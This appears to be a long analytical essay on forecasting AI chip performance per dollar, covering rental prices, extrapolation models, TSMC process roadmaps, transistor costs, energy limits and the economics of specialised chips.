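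Rents are clearly rising for chips from the past few years, but the trend for the oldest chips is unclear. Gopal and Jayaprakash reported for Reuters that the cloud company Nebius raised its pay-as-you-go rates for some Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 per cent in October, its second increase in three months. AIMultiple's *GPU index* shows that the median advertised rent for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026, while the median for chips from before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06.

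Rising rents on unchanged chips mean that demand grew faster than supply. They are weak evidence of whether hardware is improving. A forecaster who measured performance per dollar by rent alone would conclude that it fell in 2026. If the shortage then ended and rents halved, they would record a twofold gain even though the chips were the same.

### One product in several series

Amazon's Trainium2 first appears in Epoch AI's data in early 2024, with 4.7 times the performance per dollar of the H100. On a chart of the best chip available, it could look like a several-fold jump in one quarter. But it raised the spending-weighted average by less than 1 per cent, because Amazon spent only about $60 million on the chip that quarter, out of the $22.4 billion that all buyers spent on AI chips. An index of rental prices for Nvidia's chips would not include it.

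If a new chip offers ten times the performance per dollar of everything else and accounts for 5 per cent of spending, the average rises by 45 per cent. At half of all spending, the average is 5.5 times as high. If manufacturers need several years to build enough of the new chips, most buyers have to wait for the gain, and a sudden jump in the best chip's performance per dollar becomes a few years of fast growth in the average.

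Purchase price is a better basis than rent for judging a one-time gain, because rent depends heavily on how scarce chips are at the time. The comparison also has to use the same number format, or TPP, and the same kind of price for both chips. The TPU v6e's 5.9-fold lead over the H100 isn't a like-for-like price comparison, because it compares Google's cost with Nvidia's selling price. The GB300's 2.3-fold lead uses the same kind of price on both sides.

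## Extrapolating the trend

Forecasting from the growth rate of past chips requires assuming a shape for the curve. The common shapes look nearly the same over the past but differ in how growth ends.

### A constant rate

The plainest assumption is that performance per dollar keeps doubling at the same interval:

performance per dollar after t years = today's level × 2^(t ÷ doubling time)

This formula assumes a constant growth rate. If growth stops, the forecast is too high from then on, by a factor that doubles with every doubling time.

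In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) measured how wrong such forecasts usually are. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They then made about 6,400 forecasts from past dates. For each forecast, they estimated the rate of decline from the previous five yearly changes, extrapolated it up to 20 years ahead, and compared the result with what happened.

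Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount plus a random shock, and nothing later pulls the cost back to the old line. The expected squared error of a forecast then grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes behind the estimate. The first term comes from shocks that have yet to happen. The second comes from the error in the estimated rate, which adds up year after year.

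The errors did grow with the horizon in this way, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because shocks come in runs, so an unusually good year tends to precede another good one. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the formula fitted well. Using more past data reduced the errors about as expected if growth rates are fairly stable. Forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to be too optimistic, although few data series were long enough to test them.

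In their data, the cost of a transistor fell by about 39 per cent a year over 38 years. From that record, their full formula gives a central forecast of a 150-fold improvement over the next ten years, with a 95 per cent range from about 15-fold to 1,500-fold. Because the range extends tenfold in either direction, a tenfold one-time gain that arrived over a decade would be at the edge of the ordinary variation around this trend and hard to recognise in the data.

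Some of the 53 histories contain breaks, and the measured errors include their effect. Breaks have evidently not been large or common enough to make extrapolation useless. But the test somewhat overstates how reliable extrapolation is, because Farmer and Lafond chose the technologies by looking at their whole record. That made them less likely to include a technology that improved for a while and then stalled, which is the case that matters here.

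### Cost and cumulative production

The experience curve, or Wright's law, ties progress to production instead of time. Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 after studying aircraft manufacture:

unit cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−w)

Every time the total number of units ever made doubles, the cost falls by the same percentage, 1 − 2^(−w). The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

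Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such formulas on 62 technologies, again by forecasting from past dates. Wright's law did best, with the constant exponential close behind. A formula based only on each year's production, which captures economies of scale but not accumulated learning, did worse over short horizons. Another, which combined time with cumulative production, fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

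Wright's law and the constant exponential perform alike because production of almost every technology in the data grew roughly exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a rate g, Wright's law makes the cost fall at a constant rate, w × g. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) found the same with 51 technologies and a random-walk version of the law. It also showed that Wright's law can beat the constant exponential by much only if production growth fluctuates a great deal, which it seldom did. The test favored Wright's law by supplying the true future production, which no real forecaster has.

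Past data therefore can't show which law is right, but the two laws predict different outcomes when an industry stops growing. Suppose a product's output has long grown by 40 per cent a year, and its cost falls by 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production. Cumulative production is then 3.5 times the latest year's output and doubles about every two years. If output now stays flat, the next doubling takes 3.5 years, the one after that seven, and the next 14. Costs keep falling, but a tenfold reduction would take about 4,500 years. Under Wright's law, then, costs fall more and more slowly once production stops growing, with no step change.

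The recent boom in AI chips could have the opposite effect. Vladimir Nesov raised this possibility in the discussion under his post *Slowdown After 2028*, which is about how AI training will grow once spending levels off. Advances in chip manufacturing take many years, so the boom may not affect efficiency until the 2030s. But Nesov also noted that experience had not obviously been a major factor in recent chip progress.

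Walden Rhines, then head of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, was much more confident. In Scientific American's *Moore's Law and the Future of Solid-State Electronics*, he called Moore's law a special case of the learning curve and expected the cost per switch to keep falling indefinitely, whatever the technology, as it had since mechanical switches. But Rhines counted a bit of memory and a logic transistor as the same kind of switch, and over 20 years the industry's output went from half logic to 99.6 per cent memory. Such a curve can keep falling because storage gets cheaper, even if arithmetic doesn't. Rhines accepted that the cost of logic was already falling more slowly.

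The direction of causation is also unclear. Lafond and colleagues point out that lower prices raise sales, so production may grow because costs fall. To the extent that this explains the pattern, making more chips would not by itself make them cheaper.

### A ceiling

Cotra's model uses a logistic curve, which grows exponentially at first and then levels off. A simple version is:

performance per dollar = C × E ÷ (C + E)

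Here E is the level a plain exponential would have reached and C is the ceiling, both as multiples of today's level. While E is far below C, the curve nearly matches the exponential.

With Cotra's doubling time of 2.5 years and a ceiling a million times above the starting level, this curve is only 6 per cent below the plain exponential after 40 years, so a forecaster looking at those four decades would see almost no sign of the slowdown. The curve reaches half of the ceiling after 50 years and 94 per cent of it after 60, when the exponential would be at 17 times the ceiling.

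Forecasters have to estimate the height of the ceiling from evidence other than the trend. Cotra's ceiling allows six orders of magnitude of growth, half of what the previous 60 years had brought, according to *Transformative AI and Compute*. She thought her price forecast was most reliable until about 2040. Her curve flattens without a jump, so anyone who expects a one-time gain at the end has to say whether the ceiling already includes it.

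In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu used physical limits to estimate how far GPUs could improve. They modelled a GPU's speed from its transistor size and number of cores, and assumed that transistors could not become smaller than roughly a silicon atom. On those assumptions, GPU progress would stop between 2027 and 2035. They had wanted to forecast performance per dollar but found prices too hard to predict, so their plateau applies only to speed. Any fall in prices would raise performance per dollar further.

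### Faster than exponential

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised a plot of the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, starting with the mechanical calculators of 1900. On its logarithmic scale a constant exponential would be a straight line, but the points bend upwards. Kurzweil took this to mean that the growth rate itself grows exponentially:

log(performance per dollar) = a + e^(b + ct)

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, rejected a constant exponential for all six measures of storage, data transmission and calculation they analysed. Five of the measures go back to the nineteenth century.

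They could not tell what should replace it. Kurzweil's double exponential, a hyperbola (which would reach infinity in a finite year) and two plain exponentials joined at a break all fitted about equally well. These curves stay close together over the years with data but diverge widely afterwards. The pair of exponentials scored slightly better than the hyperbola on five of the six measures. If the pair is the right description, growth sped up once, as Nordhaus thought it had around 1944, and there is no reason to expect it to keep accelerating.

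### The 1,000-fold projection

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, extended Kurzweil's plot to 2023 and fitted a curve to it by eye. The newest point was AMD's RX 7600, a $270 graphics card that does 21.4 trillion operations per second. On the fitted curve, performance per dollar was doubling every 0.93 years in 2023, and the doubling time was still shrinking. The post projected a roughly 1,000-fold improvement by 2030, whereas a plain exponential would give about tenfold.

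It is unclear how the fit leads to a 1,000-fold gain, since doubling every 0.93 years gives only about 185-fold in seven years. Reaching 1,000-fold in that time would require an average doubling time of 0.70 years. When a commenter asked how the curve could give so much, the author replied that the 1,000 figure was only approximate and guessed that the true gain would be at least 100-fold.

Three of the seven years have passed. The post measures performance in FLOP/s per $1,000. The best AI chip in its table is the H100, based on its 8-bit speed and a price of $30,603. The table below starts from that chip and does not adjust for inflation. The GB300's figure combines Epoch AI's 2025 H100 price of $26,000 with the GB300's 2.33-fold lead over the H100.

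| | Trillion FLOP/s per $1,000 | Multiple of the H100 in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 at its 2023 price | 129 | 1 |
| Tenfold by 2030: level in late 2026 | 347 | 2.7 |
| Doubling every 0.93 years: level in late 2026 | 1,210 | 9.4 |
| 1,000-fold by 2030 at an even pace: level in late 2026 | 2,500 | 19 |
| H100 at its 2025 price | 152 | 1.2 |
| GB300 at the end of 2025 | 355 | 2.7 |

The GB300 reached the plain exponential's level for late 2026 about a year early, but it is far below both faster paths. Its lead over the H100 is measured in TPP, which counts two 4-bit operations as one 8-bit operation. Counting each 4-bit operation as one 8-bit operation would at most double the GB300's multiple of the H100, to 5.5.

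A chip released in 2026 would need about 3.4 times the GB300's performance per dollar to reach even the slower of those two paths. Rental prices suggest that nobody could buy such a chip in quantity. If AI chips had doubled in performance per dollar every 0.93 years, hardware matching an H100's arithmetic speed would have cost about $3,300 to buy by late 2026. But H100s still rented for $2.74 an hour that October, enough to earn back $3,300 in seven weeks, before running costs.

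A new technology could still bring the 1,000-fold gain by the end of 2030, but performance per dollar would have to double every seven months from the GB300's level.

The post's table also shows how much the result depends on which speed is used. It lists Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 gaming card, at 83 trillion operations per second. A commenter pointed out that this is the speed of the card's general-purpose units, and that its matrix-multiplication units reach up to 1,321 trillion in 8 bits. That is 16 times the listed speed, a larger factor than the plain exponential gains in seven years. Using it would put a gaming card from 2022 ahead of the GB300 in performance per dollar. But peak speed leaves out the memory and connections that large AI models need, which is a good reason to compare data-centre chips only with each other.

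Another commenter, a former chip designer, used Wikipedia's list of the cheapest computing to show that growth had been slowing. The first hundredfold improvement took six years, starting in 1997, the next took nine, and the most recent took 11 and ended with the same RX 7600. The doubling time therefore rose from 0.9 years to 1.4 and then 1.7. The list is rough, but it tracks almost the same quantity as Kurzweil's plot, and over these 26 years its curve bends in the opposite direction.

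### The tournament's forecast for 2024

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament made the opposite mistake. The organisers asked for the lowest price, in 2021 dollars, of a billion operations per second on a widely used processor by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. About 30 superforecasters answered. Hadshar converts their median for 2024 into 7 × 10^17 operations per dollar. Cotra's figure for 2025, revised in 2022, was 5.4 times higher, mostly because she counted the discounts that large companies get.

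By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate was already outside the superforecasters' 90 per cent interval for 2024. The question was about the lowest price reached by the end of 2024, so 2023 prices counted too, and another year could only increase the error. The superforecasters' forecast was much too pessimistic. Cotra's figure was also inaccurate, but closer.

This error affects the growth rate that Hadshar derived from the same answers. If prices halve every 4.1 years between 2024 and 2050, the gain is 81-fold. If the true level in 2024 was three times the forecast (a hypothetical figure) and the forecast for 2050 is unchanged, the remaining gain is only 27-fold, a doubling every 5.5 years. A forecaster who corrects the starting point has to decide whether to raise the whole path or only its first point, and the tournament's answers don't show which is right.

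### One S-curve after another

The LessWrong post explains the slower growth found in recent studies by arguing that each technology follows an S-curve, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up and then plateaus. A study of the past 15 years covers only GPUs, whose progress may be levelling off. On this view, the long-term trend continues because another technology takes over. *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) makes the same argument and adds that the Great Depression and the world wars did not meaningfully affect the long-term curve.

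If each technology brings a 1,000-fold gain and lasts 20 years, performance per dollar doubles every two years in the long run, even though each technology eventually runs out. The end of transistor shrinking would then be a temporary slowdown.

The evidence that new technologies reliably replace old ones is weak, though. Kurzweil's plot contains only four changes of technology, and integrated circuits have now dominated for about 50 years. The plot also shows only the technologies that became dominant. In other fields, a successor has often failed to appear. Farmer and Lafond note that the price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no trend, and that nuclear electricity has generally become two to three times more expensive.

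The argument also doesn't establish how long the lull would last. If performance per dollar had been doubling every 2.2 years and then stayed flat for ten years, the next technology would need a 23-fold gain just to return to the old trend.

### Counting one-time gains twice

A technology that follows an S-curve raises performance per dollar and then stops improving it, so it provides a one-time gain. A move to shorter number formats does too. If the long trend consists of gains like these, a forecaster who extrapolates the trend and adds a one-time gain counts that gain twice.

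When another commenter suggested that falling profit margins would speed up progress in performance per dollar, Nesov was wary of adding any one-time factor to Moore's law, "because a lot of it is probably built out of such factors". People notice different factors at different times, and each one looks exceptional to whoever has just noticed it.

Later in the same discussion, a commenter forecast that performance per dollar would grow 1.4-fold a year until 2045. The forecast assumed that arithmetic per unit of chip area would grow 1.25-fold a year, manufacturing would get about 5 per cent cheaper a year, and a fall in Nvidia's margin would bring a one-time fourfold gain. Spread over 20 years, the fourfold gain is 1.07-fold a year, and 1.25 × 1.05 × 1.07 is 1.4. Without the fall in margin, growth would be 1.31-fold a year. Someone who took 1.4 as the underlying trend and then added the fall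 in margin would count that gain twice, making their estimate four times too high.

Nesov's objection is right if the trend continues. It doesn't apply if the trend has stopped completely, because then there is no extrapolated growth for the gain to overlap with. A slowing trend is harder to assess. If performance per dollar doubles every five years instead of every 2.2, some of that growth may well come from specialised designs and lower prices, and only the rest of the gains from those sources can be added to the extrapolation.

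The objection is also a reason to expect more gains than people can name today. Nesov observed that Moore's law kept going even though it was always hard to predict what would sustain it. Cotra's list, which covers a little over half of the growth she assumed for 20 years, may be about as complete as such lists usually are. But the unforeseen gains of the past came from an industry that kept spending more on research, and Todd worried that this spending would level off. It seems safer to count the gains one can name and treat any others as possible but unquantified.

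## How much room transistor shrinking has left

The first gain on Cotra's list is a factor of three from more efficient transistors. For decades, chip makers improved transistor efficiency mostly by making transistors smaller. They can still shrink them, but each new generation now adds little density and costs much more to manufacture.

### How far the trend has slowed

In October 2026, Koomey presented evidence of a slowdown from a new processor database that Koomey's firm built with colleagues at MIT. Koomey's chart compares the trend in transistors per CPU with a doubling every two years, but the trend line covers all 50 years of data, so it shows the average growth rate over that period, not the current rate. The team planned to release the full database in November 2026, though MIT had first announced a launch in early 2025.

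The number of transistors per chip depends on chip size as well as density, so manufacturers' plans are a better guide to density. The industry calls each generation of manufacturing process a node. Names such as "3 nm" no longer match any physical dimension. Neighbouring transistor gates at that node are about 48 nm apart, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023).

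TSMC began high-volume production of its 2 nm process, N2, in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*. The table lists TSMC's promises for its next few processes, taken mostly from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). N2P is an improved version of N2.

| New process | Compared with | Production | Density | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed |
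|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | N2P | 2027 | 1.07–1.10× | 8–10% higher | 15–20% lower |
| N2U | N2P | 2028 | 1.02–1.03× | 3–4% higher | 8–10% lower |
| A14 | N2 | 2028 | 1.2× | 10–15% higher | 25–30% lower |
| A13 | A14 | 2029 | 1.06× | Not stated | Not stated |

A14 is the only full new generation in the table. It is 20 per cent denser than N2 and comes about two and a half years later. At that rate, density grows roughly 8 per cent a year and doubles every nine years.

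One reader of the roadmap contrasted this with the move from 45 nm to 32 nm, which raised density 2.1-fold. Another objected that makers now release new nodes more often, in smaller steps. That is true of minor revisions such as N2U and A13, but the computer architect John Hennessy (2026) finds in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* that the time between nodes is increasing.

Physical limits on manufacturing have been a poor guide to when shrinking would stop. Chip makers print circuits with light, and a standard formula for the smallest spot a lens can produce seemed to rule out many details they later printed. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) describes how they got around it by distorting the pattern in advance so that the blurred image came out right. Asterisk reported in 2023 that the head of the industry's roadmap expected printing with light to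 reach its limits around 2029. TSMC (2026) has since announced plans to start production on two new processes in 2029, neither of which needs the newest and most expensive generation of printing machines.

### Density, energy and cost

Shrinking transistors used to improve density, energy use and cost together. The three now improve at different rates because they depend on different things.

How much density improves depends on the kind of circuit. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's N2 process has a major advantage over Intel's 18A* shows that the cells of SRAM, the fast memory on a processor chip, are the same size in TSMC's N3E process as in the older N5. If logic fills half of a chip and becomes 1.23 times as dense, and the other half does not shrink, the whole chip becomes only 9 per cent smaller. For its A14 process, TSMC promises the same 1.23-fold density gain for logic and a 1.2-fold gain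 for a chip that is half logic, so it must expect memory and other circuits to shrink again.

A chip's energy use depends on voltage and increasingly on wires. To send a signal, a chip must charge a wire, which takes energy in proportion to the wire's capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) and the square of the voltage. Ho and colleagues find that wire capacitance per centimetre hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. More transistors also need more wiring, so wires now probably use more energy than the transistors they connect.

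Even so, A14 improves energy efficiency more than density. It cuts power by 25 to 30 per cent at the same speed, so it does 1.3 to 1.4 times as much work per joule. At that rate, work per joule would double every five to six years. GPUs had previously doubled their work per joule about every 2.7 years, with help from better designs. Recent GPUs have also gained speed by using more power and costing more, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026).

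The cost of a transistor depends on the price of a wafer, the 300-millimetre disc of silicon on which a fab makes many chips at once:

change in cost per transistor = change in wafer price ÷ change in density

An N2 wafer costs about $30,000. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) cites supply-chain sources that put the older N3 at $25,000 to $27,000 and another report that put it at $20,000. The News' *TSMC, Apple eye 1.4nm chips as costs surge ahead of 2028* gives an estimate of $45,000 for an A14 wafer. N2 is about 15 per cent denser than N3, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike*. The table shows the cost per transistor over two generations, assuming an N3 wafer costs $26,000.

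| Process | Wafer price | Density (N3 = 1) | Cost per transistor (N3 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 | $26,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| N2 | $30,000 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| A14 | $45,000 | 1.38 | 1.25 |

Moving from N3 to N2 leaves the cost per transistor unchanged, and moving from N2 to A14 raises it by a quarter. An A14 wafer would have to cost less than $36,000 for its transistors to be cheaper than N2's. If an N3 wafer actually costs $20,000, transistors cost 30 per cent more on N2 than on N3, and 63 per cent more on A14 than on N3.

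A16, which TSMC designed for data-centre chips, looks worse by this measure. It is at most 10 per cent denser than N2P, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* reports a rumoured price 50 per cent higher than N2's. That would make each transistor at least 36 per cent more expensive. Buyers would be paying for higher speed and lower power use.

All these prices come from leaks and estimates, but an analyst's model of manufacturing costs supports the same conclusion. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 at N5 and will cost about $11 at A16. Bajarin is more confident in the upward trend than in the exact figures. Equipping a fab to process 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at N5 and costs $28 to $30 billion at N2 and A16, partly because makers can reuse less of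 their old equipment. Large chips are also more likely to contain a defect, so more of each wafer is wasted.

Part of the current price reflects scarcity. TSMC plans to charge 5 to 10 per cent more for both old and new processes from 2027, according to Sims's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes*, and TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reports notices of larger increases. Competition could push prices down. The Japanese company Rapidus intends to sell 2 nm wafers for about $20,000 in 2027, according to Shilov's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC* (2026).

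But a cheaper wafer may hold fewer transistors. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared* gives N2 a density of 313 million transistors per square millimetre, against 238 million for Intel's 18A and 231 million for Samsung's SF2. If Rapidus only matched Intel's density, its transistors would be about 12 per cent cheaper than TSMC's, rather than a third.

### What a buyer of AI chips gains

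More expensive transistors do not necessarily mean that a dollar buys less computing, because silicon is a small part of the price of an AI accelerator. An H100 is 814 square millimetres, so a wafer fits at most 86 chips of that size. Even if half of them were unusable, the processed silicon in each good chip from a $30,000 N2 wafer would cost about $700, whereas an H100 cost $26,000 in 2025.

Suppose Nvidia made a chip of the same size on A14 instead. The silicon would cost about $350 more, and the chip would have 1.2 times as many transistors. If its speed rose in proportion and the other costs and profit stayed the same, performance per dollar would rise by about 18 per cent, even though each transistor would cost more. Faster switching would add to this gain, while the extra memory needed to keep the additional circuits in use would reduce it.

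Denser chips spread the cost of packaging, memory and profit over more arithmetic, which helps explain how performance per dollar kept growing after transistors stopped getting cheaper. If those costs fell sharply, silicon would make up more of the price and shrinking transistors would help less.

### How much comes from density

Romeo Dean, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, estimated in the same online exchange as Todd how much recent AI chips owe to shrinking. With the number format held constant, speed per unit of chip area had grown about 1.35-fold a year. Dean attributed 1.25-fold of this to denser transistors and 1.1-fold to Nvidia's designs, which got more arithmetic out of each transistor. (The two factors multiply to slightly more than 1.35 because they are rounded.)

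Transistor density accounts for about 70 per cent of the growth in speed per unit of area, measured on a logarithmic scale. If density stopped improving and design kept improving at the same pace, speed per unit of area would double about every seven years instead of every 2.3.

Dean expected transistor density to keep growing until 2045, but more slowly, at 1.1- to 1.2-fold a year, assuming that nobody builds artificial general intelligence before then. TSMC's planned density gains from N2 to A14 are a little below that range.

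One reply applied Todd's worry about research spending to transistor density. AI chips will probably fund most chip research, so if spending on them levels off, density gains could slow sharply. Phones and other products might still pay for some research. But AI and other high-performance chips have already overtaken phones in TSMC's business, and Bajarin argues that without AI the rising cost of each new node would have slowed progress drastically. The objection seems sound, but it doesn't establish how quickly progress would slow, and TSMC has already paid for much of the work behind A14.

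### Energy limits

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

minimum heat = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ordinary chips erase information all the time. For example, a circuit that adds two numbers and keeps only the sum loses the information needed to recover the originals.

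Today's chips use less than a million times this minimum, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Says Computing's Easy Gains Are Ending* (2026). Conventional chips can't close most of that gap, partly because heat makes electric charges move at random. In a simple model, if the energy barrier that holds a bit in place is n times Landauer's bound, this motion has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of overcoming it at any given moment, so a bit at the bound is as likely to flip as not.

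An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion clock cycles a second. If noise had one chance per cycle to flip each transistor, switching would have to use about 67 times the minimum energy to limit errors to one a second. Ho and colleagues similarly assume that reliable switching takes 10 to 100 times the minimum.

One arithmetic operation also requires many transistors to switch. Ho and colleagues start from a multiplier for 4-bit numbers with about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch in a typical operation. Control circuits can raise that number considerably, so Ho and colleagues allow for anything from 30 to 3,000. Each time a transistor switches, it also has to charge at least one wire.

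Lower voltages would save energy in both transistors and wires. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts. The theoretical minimum is 0.036 volts, but one study of actual circuits found that below about 0.2 volts, leakage wastes more energy than the lower voltage saves. Another study put the practical minimum at 0.5 volts. Going from 0.7 to 0.5 volts would halve the energy needed to charge a wire, and going to 0.2 volts would cut it by a factor of twelve.

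Markov notes that circuits at very low voltages may use 100 times less energy but run more slowly. A slower chip at the same price delivers less performance per dollar of hardware, so part of the remaining gain in energy efficiency would lower the quantity that Cotra's factor is meant to raise.

Ho and colleagues gave each of these quantities a plausible range and repeatedly drew random values from those ranges. Their central estimate of the limit was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They assumed that a 16-bit operation needs 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, which makes the limit 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation in either direction is a factor of five, so the remaining gain could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

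Newer chips have used up only a little of this room. Nvidia rates the B300, the processor in the GB300, at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second and up to 1,400 watts. That is 1.8 × 10¹² operations per joule, about a quarter more than the H100, and leaves room for a further improvement of about 160 times. For 4-bit operations, the remaining room is about 440 times, because the B300 does only six times as many 4-bit operations as 16-bit ones, rather than 16 times as many.

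Shrinking would supply only part of that gain. The rest would have to come from lower voltages, simpler control circuits and wires with less capacitance. The industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite projects that the distance between gates will fall only from 48 to 38 nm by 2037. If the other dimension shrinks by the same proportion, density rises 1.6-fold and wires become about a fifth shorter. Much smaller transistors seem physically possible. The estimate excludes hardware that avoids these limits, such as circuits that recover the energy used in each switching operation.

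Energy is also a small part of the cost of computing today. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years, a tenth of the chip's price in 2023. The energy limit would therefore matter mainly if hardware became much cheaper, the case Cotra foresaw.

### The last gain from shrinking

TSMC's published plans would give a chip now made on N3 about 1.5 times the density by 2029 (1.15 × 1.2 × 1.06). After that, chipmakers could stack transistors on top of each other. Jacobs reports in *IBM unveils sub-1-nanometer chip architecture that stacks 100 billion transistors* that IBM has shown a design that bonds transistors in pairs and fits about twice as many into the same area as its 2 nm chips. IBM expects the industry to adopt the design within a decade. Density would then be 2.3 times N3's if stacking replaced the shrinks planned after N2, or 2.9 times if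 it came on top of them. IBM has not shown that stacked transistors would be cheaper.

A reasonable range for the last gain in performance per dollar is therefore from no gain to a threefold gain. Processes that already have a production date would provide a gain of about 1.5-fold. There would be no gain if the price of AI chips came to follow the cost of their transistors. A threefold gain would require stacking to work at scale and the other costs of a chip to stay roughly constant. Dean's forecast implies at least a fivefold gain in density by 2045, but it assumes that the trend continues at a slower pace.

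Cotra's factor of three is at the top of this range, and it is measured from 2020 chips, so some of that gain has already happened. Replacing it with 1.5 would halve her overall estimate, from 144-fold to 72-fold. Even the threefold gain would take until the mid-2030s, which is too slow and too small to be a step change without better chip design or lower prices.

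## Why a slowdown favours specialised chips

Engineers have always been able to design a chip for one kind of calculation, but whether this is profitable depends on how fast general-purpose processors are improving. When that improvement ends, specialised chips can become worth designing, and switching to them can bring a one-time gain in performance per dollar.

### A fixed lead over a moving rival

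A CPU has to run any program reasonably well, so its designers use much of the chip for fast memory and for circuits that predict what a program will do next. A specialised chip can use that space for arithmetic. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) compares an Intel server CPU with Nvidia's P100 GPU. The GPU's clock runs at about a third of the CPU's speed, but the GPU does 3,584 calculations at once instead of 28 and moves data to and from memory almost ten times as fast. A chip like this helps most when a task splits into many independent parts, follows a predictable pattern, needs little data per calculation and can be done at low precision.

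The drawback of specialised chips is that they are expensive to design. In 2018, developing one cost about $80 million with the newest manufacturing process and $30 million with an older one. Intel could spread its costs over roughly 400 million processors a year, while a specialised chip might sell only thousands of units.

Meanwhile the CPU keeps improving. If a specialised chip starts out s times as fast and CPUs improve at a yearly rate λ, they catch up after:

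years = ln(s) ÷ ln(1 + λ)

According to US government statistics, CPU performance per dollar improved by 48 per cent a year from 2000 to 2004 and by 8 per cent a year from 2008 to 2013. At 48 per cent a year, CPUs would take about six years to catch up with a specialised chip that had ten times their performance per dollar, and less than two years to catch up with one that had twice as much. At 8 per cent, they would take about 30 years and nine years respectively.

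### The break-even volume

Thompson and Spanuth model a buyer who can get either one specialised chip or, for the same money, a series of CPUs, each better than the last. The specialised chip is the better choice if it does more work over the whole period of T years:

speedup ≥ ((1 + λ)^T − 1) ÷ (T × ln(1 + λ))

The right-hand side is the average speed of the CPUs over the period, as a multiple of their speed at the start. T depends on how much more the specialised chip costs:

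T = (m ÷ 2) × (1 + F ÷ (κ × N))

Here m is the four years a buyer keeps a CPU, F is the $30 million design cost, κ is the $50 it costs to manufacture either chip, and N is the number of specialised chips. The model assumes that a CPU's price also covers $50 of fixed costs and that both makers charge the same percentage markup, which cancels out.

Suppose buyers want 86,000 specialised chips. Spreading the design cost over them adds about $350 to the price of each, bringing it to $400, while a CPU costs $100. For $400, a buyer could instead use four CPUs, one after another, over 16 years. To break even, the specialised chip must match the CPUs' average speed over that period. If CPUs improve by 48 per cent a year, that average is 84 times their starting speed. If they improve by 8 per cent a year, it is only twice their starting speed.

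The table gives Thompson and Spanuth's break-even volumes, along with the years of use that their formula implies.

| Speedup | Volume needed at 48% | Volume needed at 8% | Years of use at 48% | Years of use at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100× | 83,000 | 15,000 | 16.5 | 84 |
| 10× | 167,000 | 27,000 | 9.2 | 47 |
| 2× | 1,000,000 | 81,000 | 3.2 | 16 |

Nobody will run a chip for 84 years, so the volumes can't be taken literally. A more realistic version keeps the same costs but limits the specialised chip to six years of use and lets the other buyer run several CPUs at once. In this version, when CPU progress slows, the break-even volume falls from about 93,000 chips to 27,000 for a tenfold speedup, and from 1.2 million to 160,000 for a twofold speedup. The slowdown still makes specialised chips much easier to justify, but the effect is a little over half as large as in the original model.

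In this version, slowing CPU progress further, from 8 per cent to zero, lowers the volume needed to justify a specialised chip with a tenfold speedup only from 27,000 to 21,000. The CPU slowdown has therefore already provided most of the push towards specialisation that it can.

### The move to GPUs

The years after 2004 are roughly a natural experiment, because CPU progress slowed for physical reasons unrelated to AI. CPU speed on a standard set of test programs had risen by 52 per cent a year since 1985, but after 2005 it rose by 22 per cent a year. Over the next several years, researchers moved neural networks to GPUs.

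In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) mentioned the limit on CPU clock speeds as background to their work. They trained single layers of a neural network on an Nvidia GTX 280 and on a dual-core CPU with a well-optimised mathematics library. The GPU was 13 times as fast on the smallest layer and 73 times as fast on the largest, where it took 29 minutes per million examples and the CPU took more than a day.

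The larger speedups seem to be due in large part to the CPU's poor performance on large layers. Between the second and third of the four layer sizes, the number of connections grew ninefold, while the GPU's running time grew 7.5-fold and the CPU's grew 31-fold. If the CPU's time had also grown ninefold, the GPU's lead on the third size would have been 19-fold instead of 68-fold.

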